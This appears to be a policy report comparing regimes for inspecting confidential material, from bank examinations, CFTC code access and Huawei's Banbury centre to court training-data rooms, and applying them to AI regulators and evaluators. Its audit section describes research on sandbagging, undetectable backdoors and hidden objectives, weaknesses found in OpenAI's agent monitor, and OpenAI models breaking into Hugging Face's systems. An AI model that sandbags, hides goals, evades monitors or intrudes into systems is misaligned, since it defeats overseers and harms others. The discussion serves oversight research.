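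In August 2026 two American agencies, the OCC and FDIC, told examiners to focus on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). This could help examiners act faster on the biggest dangers. It could also discourage warnings, like those at Silicon Valley Bank, about poor management that has not yet caused losses.

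### The email breach at the OCC

On 11 February 2025 Microsoft warned the OCC about unusual activity in the OCC's email system. An intruder had taken over an account with administrator privileges and was using it to read staff email. Fortune (2025), citing a draft letter to Congress, reported that the hackers had access to roughly 150,000 emails from May 2023 onwards. The mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that more than 100 accounts were hacked.

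The emails contained information about banks' financial condition. Robertson and colleagues add that banks also regularly send the OCC assessments of how vulnerable they are to hackers. Some of the material they send comes from National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information in terrorism and espionage cases. At the time, the OCC had not told banks whether the intruder had obtained any of this material.

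The agency was slow to explain the breach. Its first public notice, on 26 February, mentioned a limited number of accounts, and it did not declare a major incident until 8 April. Many banks learned about the breach from the press, according to Sagalow (2025). In a letter to bank chief executives on 14 April, the OCC (2025) confirmed that the intruder had accessed supervisory information from banks, but said outside investigators had found no sign that the intruder had moved into its other systems.

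JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, and Sagalow lists Bank of America as well. Citigroup, which was under an OCC order to fix earlier problems, kept sending information as before. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' decision signaled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority". Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow that the banks' position was not crazy, because they owe other people confidentiality too. Goss seems closer to the truth, because the banks stopped only electronic transfers and the examiners in their offices could still see what they needed. But the breach had reduced the OCC's control over how it received evidence, and Citigroup's example suggests that a bank in trouble with its supervisor felt less free to object.

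### Reading files at the bank

In July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC accepted much of the banks' argument. Under their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), a bank tells examiners which requested documents it considers highly sensitive. Examples include network diagrams, succession plans and detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the bank's systems. If the examiners agree, they can read the documents at the bank, view them remotely on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarized version. They can still take a document for their records if they need it and their superiors approve.

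The nuclear safeguards rule on design documents is similar, but bank examiners have more freedom to insist on a copy. The arrangement would suit many of an AI developer's records, such as incident reports and descriptions of training methods. It would reduce the damage from a hack of the inspectorate, but not from a hack of the developer.

The agencies also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if a breach compromises their supervisory information. Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours, while nobody can enforce the agencies' promise. The promise is also subject to "applicable legal considerations", which the agencies do not define, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal banking agencies adopt coordinated approach to protect highly sensitive information*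 (2026).

SIFMA wants to go further. It recommends screen-sharing sessions, oral-only briefings, and bank-hosted software that records what examiners view and restricts copying. It also wants penetration test results and detailed network diagrams to never leave the bank. Some banks already decline to provide certain files.

These measures protect secrets, but several would weaken the examination. If the bank's software records every page an examiner opens, the bank can work out what the examiner suspects. In a screen-sharing session, bank staff control the screen. SIFMA also suggests screenshots because data is harder to extract from them than from a spreadsheet, but this also makes them harder for examiners to analyze. An inspector at an AI developer would face the same problem with training logs, which are far too long to read one screen at a time. The inspector would need to search the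 logs and run calculations on them without the developer seeing each query.

### Regulation Automated Trading

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Computers place many of the orders, and a faulty program can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a trading firm whose stock business the CFTC did not supervise, updated the software on only seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent out a flood of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

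In December 2015 the commission proposed CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), which it expected to cover about 420 firms. They would have had to

- register with the agency, even if they traded only their own money;
- test their programs and put limits on the orders the programs could send; and
- keep a repository of all source code used in live trading, with a record of who changed it, when and why.

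The repository would have counted as an ordinary business record, open to officials from the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena. A subpoena is a formal demand for evidence that the recipient can contest in court before complying. The proposal did not require firms to send all their code to Washington, but officials could have asked for it at any time, and this on-demand access became the most controversial part.

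The commission received 54 comment letters and, after a public discussion in June 2016, another 19, all of which expressed concern. Trading firms argued that their code was their most valuable property. A rival that reads a trading program can predict its orders, profit at its owner's expense, and copy the parts that work. The industry had already worried about this in 2009, when the programmer Sergey Aleynikov copied parts of Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading code before leaving for a start-up.

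Firms also doubted that the government could keep code safe. In 2015 the federal personnel office had disclosed that hackers had stolen the background check records of more than 21 million people. In 2012 the exchange operator CME had complained that outside academics working at the CFTC itself had published research based on confidential trading data, and the agency suspended the research programme.

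### The compromise and the withdrawal

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (November 2016) offered a compromise. Only firms with large trading volumes would have to comply, which cut the expected number to about 120. They would keep their code for five years, and officials could get it either with a subpoena or through a "special call", which needed a vote of the commissioners. The vote would have prevented junior staff from browsing code out of curiosity, but firms that received a special call could not have appealed to a judge before handing over their code. For many firms, the chance to appeal was the point of a subpoena. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo voted against the compromise partly for this reason. He took over the agency a few months later, and the proposal went no further.

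In June 2020 the commission voted 3–2 to withdraw both versions. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rules out any future proposal to make market participants divulge source code without a subpoena. Heath Tarbert, then chairman, called the source code requirement the most problematic part of the old plan. He also complained that the plan would have locked in a 2015 list of safety controls, and other critics had objected to its cost. Secrecy was not the only reason for the withdrawal, but the trading firms won most completely on that issue.

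The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), puts the duties on exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It must also tell the CFTC about significant disruptions and check all electronic orders before they trade. The rules and controls must be reasonable, but the exchange largely decides how to design them. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who supported the principles, said in 2020 that they merely codified what exchanges were already doing.

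This is a sensible way to stop a runaway program, because every order has to pass through the exchange, which can block it without knowing why the program sent it. It's less useful for finding out what a program was designed to do. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of placing large orders that he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders. The programmer who built his software testified that Coscia had wanted it to act as a decoy. Investigators who already have a suspicion can still subpoena such evidence, but supervisors cannot routinely look through code for problems nobody has noticed yet.

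AI developers have no equivalent of an exchange for their internal work. A regulator could monitor what a public chatbot writes, as an exchange monitors orders, but it would learn nothing about a model that the developer uses only for its own research.

### Why banks accept what trading firms refused

In return for opening their files, banks get government insurance on each customer's deposits, up to $250,000, and loans from the central bank in a crisis. Without the insurance, few people would leave their savings with an unfamiliar bank. The public also bears some of the cost when a bank fails, so it is hard to argue that the bank's condition is a private matter. Many of the trading firms held no customers' money, and the CFTC offered them no insurance.

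Banks also need a licence, and examinations have been a condition of it since Congress created national banks in the 1860s, so new bankers know the terms before they start. The CFTC tried to impose its terms on firms that were already trading profitably, some of which it had never registered. The Monsanto case on pesticide data depended on a similar difference, between companies that submitted secrets under known terms and those whose terms changed afterwards.

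The risk of copying only partly explains why trading firms resisted supervisors more firmly than banks did. Stolen trading code may start making money for a rival within days, while stolen loan files may only help it win over some borrowers. But large banks also trade by computer, and the law on examining "all the affairs of the bank" makes no exception for their code. If the risk of copying were reason enough to keep code from any supervisor, banks should have resisted as firmly as the trading firms.

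Trust in the agency's security probably mattered, but less than what the agency could withhold from the firms. The CFTC's critics could point to hacked agencies and leaked research, but the OCC had hackers in its email for almost two years and still kept its right to examine every bank it supervised. The banks needed their licences, so they changed how they sent information rather than refusing examination. Trading firms could object to handing over source code at all, because the CFTC had little to withhold from them.

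AI developers resemble the trading firms more than the banks. They grew large without a bank-style licence or a public guarantee, and their weights are even easier to exploit than trading code, which may stop making money when markets change. A government that wants access like a bank examiner's would therefore probably have to make it a condition of something developers need, such as permission to sell their models or use large data centers. It would be more likely to get that access if inspectors could examine the files without taking copies. Courts already let opposing experts read source code in locked rooms. A similar arrangement would have addressed many of the trading firms' fears about theft, but not their objection to officials looking at the code without a judge's approval.

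## What AI regulators and outside evaluators may see today

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and model access from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, though AI developers still don't need a licence to operate, as banks do. American law requires much less. California and New York make developers publish safety documents but let them redact trade secrets, and the federal government relies on a voluntary framework. Outside evaluators have gained some of the deepest access so far through private agreements with developers, which let the developer decide what the evaluators may publish.

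### The European Union's AI Act

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The AI Act requires their developers to keep technical documentation on how each model was trained and tested. Under Article 91, the Commission can request this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must give the legal basis and purpose of each request and set a deadline.

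The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through an API (an interface that lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs) or through other technical means, including source code.

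Article 92 does not mention model weights, though "further appropriate technical means and tools" could well include them. The European Commission has since adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the procedure. According to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, its draft covered weights and the computers that host the model, as well as source code.

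A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale. The American futures regulator could not threaten comparable penalties when it asked trading firms for their code.

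A developer cannot refuse a request just because the answer contains trade secrets. Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect any trade secrets they receive, including source code, much as drug and bank regulators do. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. Hackers were able to read years of sensitive emails that an American bank regulator had kept. The duty to delete reduces that risk, but it also makes it harder to reopen an old case.

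The public gets far less information. Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, but the act's preamble says the summary should take account of trade secrets and be comprehensive rather than technically detailed. The Commission uses its July 2025 template to ask developers for the names of large public datasets and the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. It asks little more about data licensed from publishers than whether the developer used any. A newspaper may learn from the summary that a developer scraped its website, but nobody could use the summary to show that the developer left out a banned biological dataset.

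### How the Commission has used its powers

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from the summer of 2026, did not delay these powers. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggests. There is no public sign so far that the Commission has evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a developer for refusing access.

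The EU's AI Office may not have the staff to evaluate many models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit. The office also has to know what to ask for. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, quotes his complaint and describes a confidential channel that the Commission has opened for whistleblowers.

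It is uncertain how far the act covers internal models. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a powerful model it uses only to speed up its own research, the kind of model that most worries many people who want inspections.

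### Redaction in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

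A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then do two things:

- describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the information away; and
- keep the unredacted text for five years.

Nobody has to approve the redactions, and SB 53 does not give officials a routine right to read the unredacted text. The preserved text is mainly useful to the state's attorney general, who could demand it in an investigation and can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that redacts too much therefore runs some risk, but only if someone suspects it has done so.

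Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public does not receive these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The summaries give the state some limited information about internal models, but the developers write them.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger version of its RAISE Act than the one that became law. It would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security office read a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after the legislature agreed to amendments based largely on California's law, including its approach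 to redaction. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, but the office will have much less access to AI developers than the department's examiners have to banks.

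### The federal voluntary framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary review of leading models before release. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before release and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Few other terms are public. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

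The government can still put pressure on a developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department did not publicly explain its security concern at first, and it lifted the last restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations. Five senators described these events in a letter signed on 3 August and published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They asked the administration what its standards were, how it would protect confidential business information, whether independent experts could take part, and how a company could contest a decision.

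These questions matter to both sides of the trade secrets dispute. The Trade Secrets Act already forbids federal employees to leak what a developer shows them. But if the terms of access stay secret, a developer can't know what the government will ask for next, and outsiders can't tell whether officials examined a model's training or only prompted the model for a month.

### Four levels of access

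Evaluators from universities, nonprofits and government institutes depend mostly on the access developers offer them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) sorts this access into levels, which a developer can combine.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model inputs and read its outputs | Weights, internal activity and training records |
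| Grey-box | Also see some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | Most of the model's internal activity |
| White-box | Study the weights and internal activity, and train the model further | How the developer made the model |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data and internal test results, and question staff | The model itself, unless the evaluator also has one of the other levels |

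Auditors can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could let auditors run almost any analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The nonprofit OpenMined has piloted tests inside protected hardware.

Black-box access is the most common kind, and even that can end when a developer no longer wants to give it. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. A few evaluators have had much deeper access. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models, spent three weeks inside OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety group. They found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI has since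 patched those that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see what it cannot publish and report their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such teams to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR is small, has close social ties to AI companies and has only such authority as Anthropic could revoke. The point about authority seems decisive, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank that refuses its examiners access risks losing its licence.

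### What black-box access cannot settle

An outside evaluator doesn't need to see a model's weights to show that it can give correct instructions for a dangerous task, because getting those instructions from it is enough. A harmless answer is much weaker evidence that the model can't give them.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their colleagues tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Further training consistently restored the hidden abilities, sometimes after a single correct example. But it also improved some of the honest models, so a jump in scores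 did not prove sandbagging. An evaluator with only black-box access could not have used this training method.

Some hidden behaviour is practically impossible to find by testing. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret code of 64 random bits. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such codes, so an evaluator who tries a billion has roughly a one in 18 billion chance of hitting the right one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone can alter a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that nobody with black-box access can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. Testing alone therefore can't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, though this doesn't mean any developer has planted such a backdoor.

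Evaluators with access to a model's training data can find problems that testing misses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers and their colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. Four teams are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the researchers had planted the goal, so its traces in the training data may have been unusually easy to find.

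Inspectors with only black-box access also struggle to answer their other questions. Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that tests based on a model's text often miss a swap for a compressed version of the same model. Duan and colleagues (2024) tried to tell from a language model's behaviour whether particular texts had been in its training data, and in most settings they did barely better than guessing. Nor can an inspector reliably infer from a model's answers how much computation went into it. For these questions, an inspector needs training records or some proof based on them.

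### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work on AI research at Anthropic shows how much evaluators can learn from records without testing a model directly. METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. If it is, each model helps build its successor, and rules based on the old pace of progress may come too late.

METR had worked up to this over a year. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own analysis for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026 METR reviewed another report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

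For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined the underlying data between 12 August and 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training progress, the computing power used for different kinds of training, headcount, figures on AI use and forecasts for a future model, and held about fifteen interviews. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

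Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

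METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The rest is more of a judgment call, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI was helping. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Such gains may not speed up research by as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

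### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its stated reason was that rival developers could use the details to speed up their own work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main items removed as key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

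In return, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, which is similar to what California requires. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but METR acknowledges that they have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

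Outsiders can still check some of it, because the scores of public models are open to anyone and readers can see how the estimate changes with the method. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, but outsiders cannot run those models to check the scores.

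Outsiders also cannot check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had planned to examine this, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR reached any conclusion.

### Were the redactions justified?

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If a leading developer reveals which bottleneck it has overcome, rivals know where to spend their money. Such a secret may fit into one sentence, so unlike model weights, it can leak through a published report. Publication could also speed up the race, which is the danger METR was studying. And a company that could not redact anything might not have given METR access. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report.

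Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and probed its systems in May, when they tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses. These incidents are a reason to limit what evaluators store, but they hardly justify removing facts from a report that METR's staff had already read.

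The case against the redactions starts with Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible but gave readers a more reassuring picture than the company had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this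 on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The larger problem is that experts do not yet agree on how to measure these risks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" developers when there are no settled methods for doing so. An accountant can certify accounts without publishing every invoice because the accounting rules are well known. METR had to invent much of its method, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find its mistakes. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and her argument implies that readers should be careful with METR's conclusions too.

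METR also has a reason to hold back criticism, since it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Nothing suggests that METR softened its findings, but readers cannot check this for the parts they are not allowed to see.

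On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, requested METR's full report on AI research and development at Anthropic. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title sent that day, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointed out that a reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee.

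Byrne is right about that, because a confidential copy would help other developers only if it leaked. Anthropic still has grounds for caution, since parliamentary privilege means MPs can't be sued for revealing the contents in the chamber, and a bank examiner has no such protection. It would be better for a neutral official with a legal duty of secrecy to read everything and rule on each redaction, as the European Ombudsman did in the dispute over slimming drugs. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to do this in Britain, but Anthropic's refusal in September to submit a model suggests the institute could not insist on seeing the evidence.

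## Secure rooms for examining source code and training data

Anthropic could have answered the British committee's request by letting the committee members read METR's full report under supervision, without sending a copy. In a secure-room inspection like this, the secret stays on the owner's premises or in a neutral room, and inspectors come to it under rules on who may enter, what devices they may bring, and what they may write down or copy. American courts have long used such rooms for source code and, since 2024, for AI training data. The best-documented case is in Britain, where specialists with British security clearance have examined the software of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for more than a decade.

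### The Huawei centre in Banbury

British phone and internet companies bought a lot of equipment from Huawei, and the government worried that China could use it to spy or shut down networks. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Its staff examined the source code and hardware of products that British operators used or planned to use. Huawei owned and funded the centre.

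According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre's staff were on Huawei's payroll but needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. Colleagues escorted new recruits until their clearance came through, typically after six months. At the end of 2020 the centre had 39 people. They could do their core work only inside the secure building, so the Covid lockdowns slowed them down. They still finished 30 reports that year.

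In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, so the government set up the oversight board in 2014. Its chair is the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair is a senior Huawei executive. Other members come from government and the telecoms industry.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. For 2020 it concluded that the controls worked, but found that Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late and had been slow to renew the letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and staff. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed. These problems seem to have done little harm, but they show how an owner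 that funds and supplies its own inspection can slow it down without refusing anything.

### Matching source code to running software

Programmers write source code, but network equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler makes from the source code. Huawei could have shown the centre harmless source code and installed a binary made from different code. To rule this out, the centre had to compile the source code itself and compare the result with the binary in British networks.

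Suppose a small program adds two numbers and displays the date it was built. Huawei builds it on 3 March and installs it. An inspector builds the same source code on 10 March and gets a different binary, because each binary contains its build date. The inspector can easily explain this one difference. But a real product may have millions of lines of code, and its build may also record folder names, process files in a varying order or use a slightly different compiler. The inspector then finds thousands of harmless differences, and one caused by a back door (a hidden way into the system) could be among them.

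A reproducible build removes these differences. Engineers set the date, folder names, file order and exact compiler version in advance, so anyone who builds the same source code gets the same binary, bit for bit. In the example, both sides would set the date to 1 March. The inspector would then compute a hash of each binary, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. If the two hashes match, Huawei has installed the program the inspector read.

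A match covers only one version, so every update needs a new comparison, and someone still has to check which binary the network is running. A rigged compiler could also put the same back door into both builds, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984.

The NCSC expected Huawei's source code to be easy to link to the deployed product and any differences to be easy to explain. It called this standard binary equivalence and did not require the files to be identical. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the aim that the centre should "routinely show equivalence" between installed binaries and those it could build itself. In early 2019, more than eight years after opening, the centre could not do this at scale. During 2020 Huawei met the standard for eight product builds, and it promised to do so for all official versions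 of its network products sold in Britain from that December.

### What the oversight board reported

The first three reports of the HCSEC Oversight Board, including its *Annual Report 2016* (2016), concluded that Britain had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security from Huawei's equipment. The fourth, the *2017 Annual Report*, published in July 2018, offered only "limited assurance" because the centre had found shortcomings in how Huawei developed its software.

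The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher. Nobody could reliably trace Huawei's products from source code to finished software, and the board had limited confidence that Huawei understood what went into each build. One product for mobile networks contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. An engineer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *UK Government Issues Report* (2019), the centre had evaluated more than three dozen products and found major defects in software engineering and security.

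The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) went further, saying the report confirmed that its equipment had no back doors. The report could not confirm this, because the centre could not yet show that the code it had read was the code in use, and because a deliberate back door can look exactly like a careless mistake.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) again gave only limited assurance. In 2019 the centre had found critical flaws, caused by particularly poor code, in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network. Huawei fixed them and rewrote some of the code. It also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020. By the end of that year, only a quarter of the circuit boards with an outdated operating system still needed work. Yet the 2021 report found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's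 software.

Access to the source code therefore let the centre find flaws and judge how carefully Huawei worked. Tests of the finished equipment might have revealed some of the flaws, but probably not the 70 copies of OpenSSL. The centre was less successful at getting Huawei to write better software. As with the chemical weapons inspectors, there seems to be no public case of its staff leaking a company secret.

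### After Britain's 5G decision

In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G mobile networks, on conditions that included the centre's continued work. In July it reversed that decision and required operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The official reason was that new American sanctions had restricted Huawei's access to chips, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some products. The United States had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, so the reversal is weak evidence of whether the secure room worked.

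The sanctions also applied to the centre, as part of Huawei's British business. In November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate company that was not on the American list. The centre kept working because older Huawei equipment remained in British networks. But Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that the government has not published the board's annual report since 2021. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Huawei kept its promise on binary equivalence.

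The centre is probably the closest precedent for opening an AI developer's code to a rival state. A Chinese company let people with British intelligence clearance read its source code for years because its sales in Britain depended on it. An American AI developer that sells nothing in China would have no such reason to admit Chinese inspectors, so the US government would have to require it to do so.

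### The OpenAI inspection room

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train AI models. Other newspapers and groups of authors also sued. The plaintiffs needed to find out which of their works were in the training data, much as an inspector might look for banned files. OpenAI offered to let them search the data in a secure room. A California court adopted similar rules for a group of authors, who would search on a computer cut off from the internet, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

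The newspapers' rules are in the *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol*, which Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York signed on 4 October 2024.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| People | The newspapers name visitors five business days ahead. Visitors sign a secrecy agreement, show photo identification and sign a log each day. |
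| Devices | Visitors may not bring in phones, cameras, drives or their own computers. |
| Software | OpenAI provides search tools. Visitors can request others seven days ahead, and OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse. |
| Notes | Visitors may record the number of matches, file sizes and which items they found, but may not copy the data or encrypt their notes. |
| Copies | Visitors can request limited extracts for court papers. OpenAI has seven business days to supply them or object, and the court settles disputes. |
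| Monitoring | OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. |

OpenAI also had to make a reasonable effort to let searches run overnight. In a second *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), Microsoft accepted almost the same rules for data used in the later stages of training. Anthropic and a group of authors proposed similar terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). Their version also covered source code and listed the software on the computer: the programming language Python and four common packages for analysing data and text.

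The search was slow. The newspapers suing OpenAI reported on 1 November 2024 that their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room. They had found millions of their works but did not know how many more there were. They had counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and they complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had stopped searches before they finished.

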